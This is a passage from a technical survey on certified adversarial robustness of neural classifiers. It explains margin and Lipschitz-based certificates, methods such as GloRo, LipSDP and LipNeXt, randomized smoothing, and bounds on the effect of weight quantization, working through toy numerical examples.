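The two formulas agree when the rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular, because the difference between any two rows then has length √2. Designers of networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 used to impose this condition on the last layer. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) argued in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that it makes training harder when there are many classes, since turning one row forces all the others to turn. They kept only the unit length and used the differences between rows to compute the certified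 radius. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised the accuracy of one network by 4.80 percentage points and its certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 4.71. Without the perpendicular condition, similar classes can have similar rows, and a smaller gap then certifies the same radius. For two unit rows at an angle of 60 degrees, the difference has length 1, so a gap of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.3, compared with 0.212 for perpendicular rows.

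We could also derive a radius from the basic bound on the probabilities, but it would be smaller than either. By the same √2 argument, the lead p_1 − p_2 shrinks by at most √2 times the Euclidean change in the probabilities, which is at most ½ ‖W‖ times the move in h. The toy classifier's lead of 0.524 therefore guarantees the class only for moves in h of up to 0.302. This radius falls further short for confident predictions, because a lead in probability cannot exceed 1 and the radius therefore cannot exceed √2/‖W‖, here 0.577, however large the margin in logits.

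A margin and a Lipschitz constant each mean little without the other. Brau and colleagues tracked the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 image classifier as they changed one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin started at 10.2 and reached zero within a distance of about 0.07 of the original image. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. By the first formula, that radius requires a margin of only 0.34. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that a scaling layer after the logits can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily small without changing any prediction. They made this point as a criticism of Parseval networks, an earlier design that keeps each layer's constant near 1 but does nothing to enlarge the margins.

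### Using the slope near the input

Both formulas use one limit on steepness for the whole input space. A year earlier, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had proved a certificate whose limit has to hold only near the input in question. Write f_j(x) for the logit of class j as a function of the input. The gap f_c − f_j has slope ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖ at a point y. Let S_j(R) be the largest slope within a distance R of x. Then the class does not change for any input move shorter than

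max over R > 0 of min { R, min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / S_j(R) }.

The proof follows the earlier derivation, except that the slope now varies, so the change in the gap is the integral of the slope along the straight line from the old input to the new one. S_j(R) bounds the slope only inside the ball of radius R, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond R. A larger ball allows a larger guaranteed radius but may contain steeper slopes. Suppose the gap is 1.2 and the slope is at most 2 within a distance of 0.2, at most 3 within 0.4 and at most 6 within 1. The three balls give guaranteed radii of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so the middle ball is best. Hein and Andriushchenko find the best R by binary search.

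The result is exact for linear classifiers, as is the radius in representation space. It also holds for other norms if we measure the gradients in the dual norm. For example, when changes are measured in the ∞-norm, the slope is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

For any network with a linear last layer, the slope of the gap is at most L_h ‖w_c − w_j‖, so the exact S_j would give a radius of at least r / L_h. Hein and Andriushchenko argue for using a local constant because a good classifier's scores would ideally be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them. The sharp transitions alone would then determine the global constant, even for inputs far away from them, while a local constant could be smaller in the flat regions.

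S_j(R) is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko computed it for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of ReLU. The squared slope of the gap is then a sum over all pairs of hidden units. Each term multiplies the two units' last-layer weight differences, the inner product of their incoming weights and the current slopes of their activation functions. A move of length R changes a unit's input by at most R times the length of its incoming weights, so the unit's slope stays within a known range. The bound uses the largest slopes in every positive term and the smallest in every negative term. It can overestimate the squared slope because no single input has to produce all those slopes together. With 1,024 hidden units there are about a million pairs, and deeper networks require following nearly every path through the layers separately.

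The global alternative for the same network is ‖w_c − w_j‖ ‖U‖, where U is the first weight matrix. This is the weight-difference certificate with ‖U‖ as the upper bound on L_h. Hein and Andriushchenko compared the global and local radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), using several methods to reduce overfitting. The table gives the average ratio of the global radius to the local one.

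| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout (switching off random units during training) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay (penalizing large weights) | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz regularization | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than the global ones, and the local radii were larger in every setting. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would obviously be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

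### Training for a flatter gap, and the distance to real attacks

The penalty in the last row of the table is based on the theorem and averages ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖² over all training inputs x_i and all pairs of classes l and m. The usual training loss already widens the gaps between logits, and the penalty makes those gaps change more slowly as the input changes. Adding the same function to every logit changes neither the loss nor the penalty, so neither restricts functions that all the logits share. The penalty measures the slope of the gaps only at the training points, but the theorem requires a bound on the slope throughout a ball.

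A certificate gives a lower limit on the distance to the nearest class change, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. Hein and Andriushchenko reported both on MNIST for kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to each training example.

| Kernel classifier | Test error | Average attacked distance | Average guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
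| Standard penalty | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

With the new penalty, the attack had to change the image by 3.12 on average, but the proof guaranteed only 0.045, about a seventieth of that. The true distance is somewhere in between. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the gap to the bound, which again limits each term of a large sum separately. The ranking of the classifiers also depends on which measure is used. The classifier trained with the standard penalty has the largest guarantee, but the attack needed the smallest change to the image to change its prediction. So when the bounds are this loose, a larger guarantee is poor evidence that one model is more robust than another.

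The neural networks had larger guarantees than the kernel classifiers, and their guarantees were closer to the attacked distances. On MNIST, the penalty improved both the guarantees and the attacked distances, with similar or better test error. The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed, with no significant improvement in the guarantees. On a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, dropout had clearly lower test error than the penalty, similar attacked distances and slightly smaller guarantees. Hein and Andriushchenko also trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10. The penalty doubled or tripled the attacked distance, but test error was slightly worse and training took ten times as long. They had no certificate for networks of that depth, so they measured those gains only with the attack.

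### How much a global constant really loses

Tsuzuku and colleagues examined where the looseness comes from, using a small convolutional network on 28 × 28 images. They compared four distances, each in theory at least as large as the one before it. The first three were the margin divided by the computed bound on the Lipschitz constant (using the weight-difference formula), by the true global constant, and by the true local constant. The fourth was the length of the smallest successful attack. In an ordinary network, the successive distances grew by factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. Almost all the looseness therefore came from multiplying the layers' constants together, and hardly any from using a global constant instead of a local one.

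This result need not contradict Hein and Andriushchenko's factor of eight, because the two teams measured different things. Hein and Andriushchenko compared two computed upper bounds. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the true constants from gradients at random points near the data, and took the largest of these as the global constant. Their estimate misses any steep region far from the data, so 1.13 may well be too low.

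They also changed the training to make the global bound useful. Their method adds √2 c L_z to every logit except the correct one before calculating the loss, so the network gets a low loss only if the correct class leads by enough to certify a radius of c. The median certified radius rose from 0.012, which covers a change of one grey level out of 255 in about nine pixels, to 1.02. The new median is larger than 0.97, the median size of the changes that an attack had used to fool the ordinary network. The three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. On photographs of house numbers, a 16-layer residual network trained this way had a median certified radius above 0.029 and an accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 98.3% for ordinary weight decay. A stricter version with a slightly altered architecture raised the median above 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%.

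Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, proved a theorem that counters the case for local constants. If some classifier can certify every input in a finite set at radius ε using local constants, then there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those inputs and can certify all of them at ε using its global constant. The proof uses the fact that two certified inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. One can therefore draw a boundary halfway between the two groups and let the score grow in proportion to the distance from it. This function is equally steep everywhere, so its local and global constants are the same.

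The theorem shows that using a global constant need not limit what a classifier can certify on the finite set of inputs. As Leino and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves open whether training will find such a classifier and whether the computed bound on its constant will be close to the true value. Still, their measurements suggest that training can greatly narrow the gap between the global bound and the local constants. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the bound on the global constant was above 10 million, while local constants averaged at least 96. For a network trained with the global bound in its loss, the bound was 15.8 and the local average was at least 3.7. The prediction that global constants would be useless for deep networks therefore held for ordinary training but not for training designed for certification.

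A certified radius can be wrong if the constants used to compute it are wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues released. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This hardly changes the network's output, and L_h ‖w_c − w_j‖ should stay the same. But a bug made the program compute far too small a constant when weights were tiny. It reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. The program also certified any input whose logits were all equal, at every radius, although the correct radius at a tie is zero. Their own certifier uses the weight-difference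 formula with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, and they checked its code with a program verifier.

### Stable probabilities near a tie

The predicted class can change even when the probabilities change very little. In the toy example, the probabilities at h = (0.71, 0.69) are (0.495, 0.476, 0.029). Moving h to (0.69, 0.71), a distance of 0.028, swaps the first two probabilities. Each changes by less than 0.02, but the predicted class changes from 1 to 2. The basic bound holds easily here, and a better constant would not prevent the change of class.

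The probabilities can change considerably even if the predicted class stays the same. From the starting point (1, 0.4), the representation can move almost to (0.7, 0.7) without leaving the certified radius, and the probability of class 1 then falls from 0.749 to about 0.485. Anyone who uses the probability itself, for example to decide whether a person should review the case, needs the bounds on probabilities.

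Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, studied the jump in a different setting, where removing one training example changes the probabilities. They showed that a learning method can have very stable probabilities and very unstable labels. They propose returning a set of labels when the answer is close. For a chosen tolerance ε, a class is in the set if a change of less than ε in the probabilities could put it ahead of all the others by at least ε/√2. If two classes are far ahead of the rest, the set contains both exactly when their probabilities differ by less than ε/√2. With this definition, the sets for any two probability vectors less than ε apart share at least one label.

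This guarantee does not depend on why the probabilities changed, so we can combine it with the basic bound. A move of 0.028 in the toy representation changes the probabilities by at most 0.035, so ε = 0.04 is enough. The two points near the tie then both get the set {1, 2}, and the point (1, 0.4) still gets class 1 alone. Close cases get a less definite answer, and the sets are only guaranteed to overlap, so they can still differ a good deal.

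Leino and colleagues instead let the classifier abstain by adding an output equal to the highest value that a rival class could reach, relative to the leading class, within the chosen radius. If this output is the largest, the network gives no label. If two inputs both get a label and are at most twice the radius apart, they must get the same label, because their midpoint lies within the radius of both.

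### Stable labels that are wrong

A certificate applies to wrong predictions as well as right ones, because neither the margin formula nor the weight-difference formula uses the true label. Certified robust accuracy counts only correct predictions with a large enough radius, so calculating it requires labeled test data.

A classifier can have an infinite radius and still be useless. If every row of W is the same, no change in h can alter the order of the logits, so the classifier predicts the class with the largest bias for every input. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training method tends towards such constant functions if the required radius is too large.

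A large enough change to an image can change its correct label. Hein and Andriushchenko altered a handwritten 1 until each of their networks changed its prediction. The network trained with weight decay switched to 8 after a change of 1.2, and the one trained with dropout switched to 7 after a change of 1.1, though the image was still plainly a 1 in both cases. The network trained with the cross-Lipschitz penalty switched to 8 only at 2.6, when the image looked like something between a 1 and an 8, so 8 was a reasonable answer. A certificate that covered much larger changes to this image would have guaranteed the label 1 even for a recognizable 8.

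## Limiting how far the representation moves: networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The input radius r / L_h is useful only if we know L_h and it is small. The easiest upper bound on L_h to compute is the product of the spectral norms of the layers below h, counting 1 for each ReLU. In an ordinarily trained network, this product is usually so large that the radius is negligible. Researchers have looked for better ways to calculate the bound, but so far useful guarantees for large networks have come from training and designing networks so that the product is close to the true constant.

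### Why the product of layer norms is too large

Suppose the network beneath the toy classifier has two layers. The first multiplies the two coordinates by 4 and 0.5, a ReLU follows, and the second layer multiplies them by 0.5 and 4. Each layer has a spectral norm of 4, so the product bound is 16. But the second layer shrinks the coordinate that the first layer stretches, so each coordinate grows by a factor of at most 2, and the true L_h is 2. Dividing the toy classifier's radius of 0.424 by the true constant gives a radius of 0.212 in input space, while dividing by the product bound gives only 0.027. The error compounds with depth, and for five such pairs in a row the true constant is 32 while the product bound is over a million.

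ReLUs can also make the product too large. A small network can compute |t| from a single number t. The first layer outputs (t, −t), the ReLUs replace the negative one with zero, and the second layer adds the results. Both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2, although |t| never changes faster than t. The product is too large because it covers the case where both units are active at once, which never happens.

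Computing the exact constant therefore requires working out which units can be active together, and n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations. The problem is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, so no known efficient method works in general.

### Tighter bounds at a higher cost

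Semidefinite programming, a form of optimization over matrices, can give a much tighter bound. The best-known version, LipSDP, uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1. If the input of a ReLU changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) is never negative. In the |t| network, a change of a in t changes the inputs of the two units by a and −a. Let b_1 and b_2 be the resulting changes in their outputs. Then

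(b_1 + b_2)² + 2b_1(a − b_1) + 2b_2(−a − b_2) = a² − (b_1 − b_2 − a)².

The second and third terms on the left are never negative, and the right side is at most a². So the change in the network's output, b_1 + b_2, is at most |a| in size, which proves that the constant is 1. For a larger network, the program searches for nonnegative multipliers, one for each ReLU's inequality (both are 2 here), that make the same argument work with the smallest possible constant. For the two-layer network above, it finds the exact value of 2.

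The running time grows with the cube of the number of activations, so doubling that number makes it about eight times as long. The table shows ul Abdeen and colleagues' measurements for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods. GloRo uses the product of spectral norms, and the two versions of LipDiff use semidefinite programming.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Time | Memory |
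|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 77% | 35.45 | 5,520 s | 0.51 GB |
| LipDiff | 80% | 14.82 | 2,777 s | 60.05 GB |
| LipDiff, exact eigenvalues | 78% | 18.52 | 36,000 s | 51.39 GB |
| New method | 83.1% | 13.58 | 1,102 s | 0.24 GB |

The figures 35.45 and 13.58 come from different networks, each with its own weights, so the drop doesn't show that the new method calculates a tighter bound. The method replaces the joint program with a separate condition for each layer. Ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that the best value for each layer is its squared spectral norm, so the bound is again the product of spectral norms, which would be 16 for the two-layer example. The lower figure must then come from the weights that training found. To save time, the method also checks each condition only in a random low-dimensional subspace, so the bound holds with high probability rather than certainty. Calculating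 the spectral norms after training would show whether it holds.

None of these methods gave a useful bound on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. For the network ResNet-18, the new method's bound was 65,464 and LipDiff's was 52,546. With the new method's bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.0001.

Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, use the semidefinite condition to design a network instead of checking one. They factor the matrix in the condition into triangular and block-diagonal parts, and derive formulas for the weights that keep every diagonal block positive definite. Any setting of the free parameters then satisfies the condition for the chosen constant, without the need to solve a semidefinite program. The condition covers several layers at once, so each layer does not need its own constant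 of 1. On 121 tabular data sets, accuracy was 3% to 13% higher than with a leading design that composes layers of constant 1. It is an open question whether the advantage carries over to large image networks.

### Training a network against its own bound

The GloRo networks of Leino and colleagues, from 2021, use the simple product during training, through the extra output described earlier that lets a classifier abstain. If class j leads and the required radius is ε, the logit for "not certified" is

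z_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (z_i + ε K_ij),

where K_ij is a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the two logits. With a linear last layer, K_ij can be L_h ‖w_j − w_i‖. Take the toy classifier with L_h = 5. At ε = 0.05 the extra logit is 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 × 2.828 = 1.51, below the leading logit of 2, so the prediction stands. At ε = 0.1 it is 2.21, and the classifier abstains. A simpler version bounds each logit separately, which puts ‖w_j‖ + ‖w_i‖ in place of ‖w_j − w_i‖. That version would certify the toy prediction only up to 0.06, compared with 0.085.

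GloRo training adds a "not certified" class that is never the right answer. The ordinary loss penalizes a correct prediction if its margin is too small for the current L_h, and gradient descent can reduce this penalty by widening the margin or shrinking the spectral norms. The earlier method of Tsuzuku and colleagues raised every wrong logit, whereas GloRo adds a single output set by the closest competing class, so it does not penalize classes whose boundaries are far away.

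On CIFAR-10, the certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) was 58.4%, up from 51.3% for the best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee. But clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, was lower than with ordinary training (77.0% compared with 85.7%). An attack at the same radius left 69.2% of predictions correct, so the true robust accuracy is between 58.4% and 69.2%.

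This training brings the global bound closer to the local constants. On average, the lower bounds on the local constants were 35% of the global bound on MNIST, 23% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, compared with almost zero in ordinary networks. A search over all inputs showed that the true global constant was at least 83%, 70% and 47% of the bound on the three data sets, respectively. If the true constant on CIFAR-10 were exactly 70% of the bound, using it in place of the bound would raise certified robust accuracy from 58% to 64%, so tightening the global bound could add a few points at most.

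GloRo calculates spectral norms with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the norm from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping early therefore gives too large a radius. Leino and colleagues accept rough estimates during training, but certification requires running the method to convergence. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above, so stopping early doesn't overstate the radius.

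### Orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, so ‖Qv‖² = vᵀQᵀQv = ‖v‖² for every vector v. Q therefore stretches no direction more than another, which rules out the mismatch in the two-layer example. The product of any number of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its norm is exactly 1.

A designer could instead cap every spectral norm at 1. The network's Lipschitz constant would still be at most 1, but the layers could shrink most directions. If each of 32 layers reduced the difference between two images to 90% of its length, only 3.4% of the original length would remain at the end. The gaps between logits would shrink too, so the network's margins would fall along with its constant.

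Activations can lose length too. ReLU turns (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. If we scale both layers of the |t| network to norm 1, it computes only |t|/2. Many designs therefore use MinMax, which sorts the values in each pair and so preserves the vector's length. ReLU may still be usable in residual networks, where each layer adds to its input. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with a constant of 1 on a bounded region.

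Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Parseval networks add a penalty on the size of WᵀW − I to the loss. With a suitable step size, each step on this penalty turns a singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2, so 0.8 becomes 0.944 and then 0.995. Only a few such steps are practical per update, so the matrix is only nearly orthogonal and the bound is approximate. Most later designs train an unrestricted matrix θ and calculate an orthogonal one from it, for example exp(θ − θᵀ). This makes the bound exact, but training must calculate the map and differentiate through it for every layer at every step. Orthogonality is harder to enforce for convolutions, which apply the same small filter (or kernel) at every position of an image, and several designs convert the image to frequencies and back in each layer.

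### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduce computation by training the orthogonal matrices directly, without a map from unrestricted ones, and by using no convolutions. Their largest network has two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had 32 million or fewer.

Each block of LipNeXt takes an array X, with a vector of C channels at every position in the image, and computes

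σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here p is a learned code for each position, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, S moves some channels sideways, σ is the activation and b is a constant vector. Adding p or b does not change the distance between two inputs, and R, Rᵀ, M and S all preserve length.

To update an orthogonal matrix, the optimizer multiplies it by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A that it derives from the gradient. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so the updated matrix is too. Exponentials of large matrices are slow to compute, but large models need small learning rates, which keep A small. Hu and colleagues therefore approximate the exponential by I + A + A²/2 when the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05. They add one or two more terms for larger values and compute the full exponential only when the value is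 1 or more. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, the three-term formula stretches vectors by about one part in ten million.

These errors build up over many thousands of steps. At the end of each epoch (a full pass through the training data), the optimizer replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. It also uses Lookahead, a stabilizing method that moves the weights halfway back to an earlier set every few steps. The average of two orthogonal matrices may not be orthogonal (the average of I and −I is zero), so the optimizer instead adds up the small matrices A from the recent steps and applies half the total to the earlier weights. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy at 36/255 was 73.2% with both corrections, 72.3% without the replacement and 72.4% without Lookahead.

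The sideways shifts take the place of convolutions by passing information between neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues justify them with a theorem that a convolution within one channel preserves length only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so that it shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. The proof in one dimension uses the fact that a convolution that preserves length must keep perpendicular images perpendicular. Suppose a kernel has more than one nonzero entry, and the first and last are m positions apart. Two images that each contain a single bright pixel, m positions apart, are perpendicular, but the kernel's responses to them overlap at exactly one position and so are not. This argument requires a kernel less than half as wide as the image, because the image wraps around at its edges. Hu and colleagues don't state this condition, but the theorem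 can fail without it. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. The small kernels of ordinary networks meet the condition.

LipNeXt shifts one sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2% with no shifts. It fell to 79.0% with every channel shifted, perhaps because no channel then kept the original positions. The matrix R ensures that different blocks shift different mixtures of channels. Values shifted past one edge of the image return at the opposite edge. Filling the gap with zeros would avoid this, but it would reduce the representation's length, and it gave slightly lower accuracy once the network had the position code p.

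The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 because |a| and |b| are never further apart than a and b. Taking the absolute value of only half the channels is equivalent to MinMax combined with a rotation, and gave slightly lower accuracy.

Finally, the network reduces its array to a single vector h. The usual method averages each channel over all positions, but for 64 positions averaging has a Lipschitz constant of 1/8, so it shrinks every difference at least eightfold. LipNeXt instead takes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions, which has a constant of 1. The whole map from x to h therefore has L_h of at most 1, so any certified radius in representation space is also valid for the input.

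The table shows the results, with certified robust accuracy at three radii.

| Data set | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

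Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. The two-billion-parameter network for 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified robust accuracy of 41.2%. The one for a radius of 1 had 41.0% and 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters.

Much of LipNeXt's improvement comes from its size. With 64 million parameters, it certified 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 70.6% for BRONet, a 2025 design of similar size. On ImageNet, BRONet had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and extra generated images, half a point below the largest LipNeXt, which used no generated images. LipNeXt's main contribution is to make large networks practical to train. With a billion parameters, it takes 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight graphics processors, while the much smaller BRONet takes 10.5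 minutes.

Part of that speed comes from low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee then depends on the rounding throughout the network. If rounding let each of 32 blocks stretch lengths by 0.4%, the true constant could be as high as 1.14, and every stated radius would then be 14% too large.

### Lost accuracy and small radii

Critics object that these networks lose a lot of accuracy in exchange for guarantees against very small changes. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 of its 255 levels. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by less than one level. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, even a radius of 1 allows only about two thirds of a level per value. Moving from the smaller radius to the larger lowered LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 16 points.

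Hu and colleagues reply that the losses shrink as networks grow. On 400 ImageNet classes, with 32 blocks and a radius of 1, they increased the number of channels from 1,024 to 4,096. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and neither showed signs of levelling off. But this took about sixteen times as many parameters. Adding depth helped less, and certified robust accuracy stopped rising between 64 and 128 blocks. On all 1,000 classes, increasing the parameters from one to two billion raised certified robust accuracy at a radius of 1 by 1.3 points.

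Larger networks also need more data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 2.0 points but lowered it at 108/255 by 2.6. Adding generated images removed this drop, although Brau and colleagues cite a measurement, also on CIFAR-10, that each doubling of the training set added only about 5% to certified robust accuracy. The scaling results are good evidence that earlier networks were too small, but they do not show that accuracy at a radius of 1 will approach that of ordinary classifiers at any practical size.

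Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for an ordinary network without constraining its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to many copies of the input and returns the class the network predicts most often. If the network assigns shares p_A and p_B of the copies to the two leading classes, the certified radius is (s/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)), where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With s = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This is also a Lipschitz bound, because Ψ⁻¹ of each exact share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/s for any network. But a program can only estimate the shares by sampling, so the guarantee can be wrong, typically with a probability of about 0.1%. In the 2021 comparison by Leino and colleagues, smoothing certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255 and GloRo certified 58.4%,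 but smoothing took over ten hours to certify the test set and GloRo took 0.4 seconds. Smoothing is still a good option for networks that nobody can retrain and for those without a usable Lipschitz constant, such as standard transformers.

### Contractive networks as tests for verifiers

A network with a known Lipschitz constant can also be used to test verifiers, whose usual benchmarks don't come with known correct answers. When verifiers give different results because of rounding, the field's annual competition decides by majority vote. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks for which they could prove the correct answers in advance.

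One of their designs stacks D convolutional blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ < 1 in the ∞-norm. If the layers before them have a constant of L_0 and the input moves by at most ε, every entry of h moves by at most L_0 λᴰ ε. The predicted class y therefore cannot change as long as

z_y − z_k > ‖w_y − w_k‖₁ L_0 λᴰ ε

for every rival k. This is the certificate based on weight differences, with the 1-norm on the weights because the ∞-norm measures the change in h. With λ = 0.9, 20 blocks, L_0 = 1, ε = 0.1 and a weight difference of 5, a gap of 0.07 is enough.

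All five verifiers that Troxell and colleagues tested solved all 50 problems that used contractive networks, with average times between 2 and 232 seconds. With other designs, several verifiers reported a nonexistent class change when the region reached 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest real one. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, a popular verifier declared some of them safe because of a bug, which its developers have since fixed. The contractive networks exposed no such faults, probably because each block shrinks a verifier's approximation errors along with the change in the input.

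## When the weights change too

Weights usually change after training. Quantization rounds them to save memory, pruning sets some to zero, fine-tuning trains them further, and hardware faults corrupt them. These changes usually affect the layers below W as well, so h can move even if the input stays the same.

### The two-term bound

Let W′, b′ and h′ be the new weights, bias and representation. The change in the logits splits into

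z′ − z = W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h + (b′ − b).

Multiplying out confirms this, because the two W′h terms cancel. Taking lengths and applying the softmax constant of ½ gives

‖p′ − p‖ ≤ ½ ( ‖W′‖ ‖h′ − h‖ + ‖W′ − W‖ ‖h‖ + ‖b′ − b‖ ).

The bound's two main terms account for the move in the representation and the change in the weights. Suppose the toy classifier's w_1 becomes (1.9, −0.1), its w_2 becomes (0.1, 2.1), and h moves from (1, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.6), a distance of 0.283. The original h has norm 1.077, ‖W′‖ is 2.473, and ‖W′ − W‖ is 0.2, so the bound is ½ (2.473 × 0.283 + 0.2 × 1.077), or 0.457. The probabilities actually move by 0.329.

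The basic bound needed only the distance between h and h′, but this one also needs a limit on the length of h. If h is twice as long, the same rounding error in W can move the logits twice as far, so no single bound holds for all inputs unless ‖h‖ is limited. Many language models limit ‖h‖ by normalizing the hidden state just before W. For example, dividing a 4,096-dimensional hidden state by the root mean square of its entries always gives a vector of length 64, before any learned rescaling.

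The bound adds the effects of the changes in h and W even when they cancel. If h doubles and W halves, the logits of the toy classifier stay the same, but the bound is 1.32. The bound is therefore suited to comparing a model with a modified copy of itself, not two separately trained models, which can give the same outputs with very different h and W.

A bound on the change in the logits also bounds the KL divergence. *QAM-W* (2026), which describes a quantization method, approximates the divergence by ¼‖δ‖², with an error of up to ⅓‖δ‖³, where δ = z′ − z is the change in the logits. An upper bound doesn't need the error term. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is exactly the integral of (1 − t) δᵀJδ as t runs from 0 to 1, where J is the softmax Jacobian at z + tδ. Since ‖J‖ is at most ½, the divergence is at most ¼‖δ‖² for a change of any size. If only the toy weights change,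 as above, the bound is 0.0098 and the true divergence is 0.0072.

### How far each last-layer weight can move

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bounded the effect of weight changes on the margin. Suppose h stays fixed and every entry of W can move by at most ε. Each logit then changes by at most ε‖h‖₁, because the worst change moves every weight in the direction that its entry of h makes most harmful. The leading logit can fall while a rival rises, so the margin shrinks by at most 2ε‖h‖₁. The prediction is safe as long as

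ε < margin / (2‖h‖₁).

At h = (1, 0.4), ‖h‖₁ is 1.4 and the margin is 1.2, so any change to W that moves each entry by less than 0.428 leaves the prediction unchanged. This limit is exact up to rounding, because lowering both entries of w_1 by 1.2/2.8 and raising both entries of w_2 by the same amount makes the two leading logits equal at 1.4. The limit depends only on h and the margin, unlike the certified radius for a move in h, which depended on the differences between rows of W.

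The formula applies directly to simple quantization. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in quantized language models, notes that rounding to the nearest allowed value moves each weight by at most half the step between values. Rounding with any step below 0.857 therefore does not change the toy prediction. Each extra bit roughly halves the step.

Larger models have less room for rounding error. Suppose h has 4,096 entries, each 1 or −1, and the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Rounding to 8 bits allows 256 values, so each weight moves by at most 0.0004 and the margin shrinks by at most 3.2. Rounding to 4 bits allows only 16 values, which raises the limit to 54.6. A margin of 5 is therefore guaranteed to survive 8-bit rounding but not 4-bit rounding. Yet if the 4-bit rounding errors were independent and spread evenly over their range, the margin would typically change by only about 0.35.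 The worst case requires all of the more than 8,000 rounding errors to have the most harmful sign.

### Errors from earlier layers

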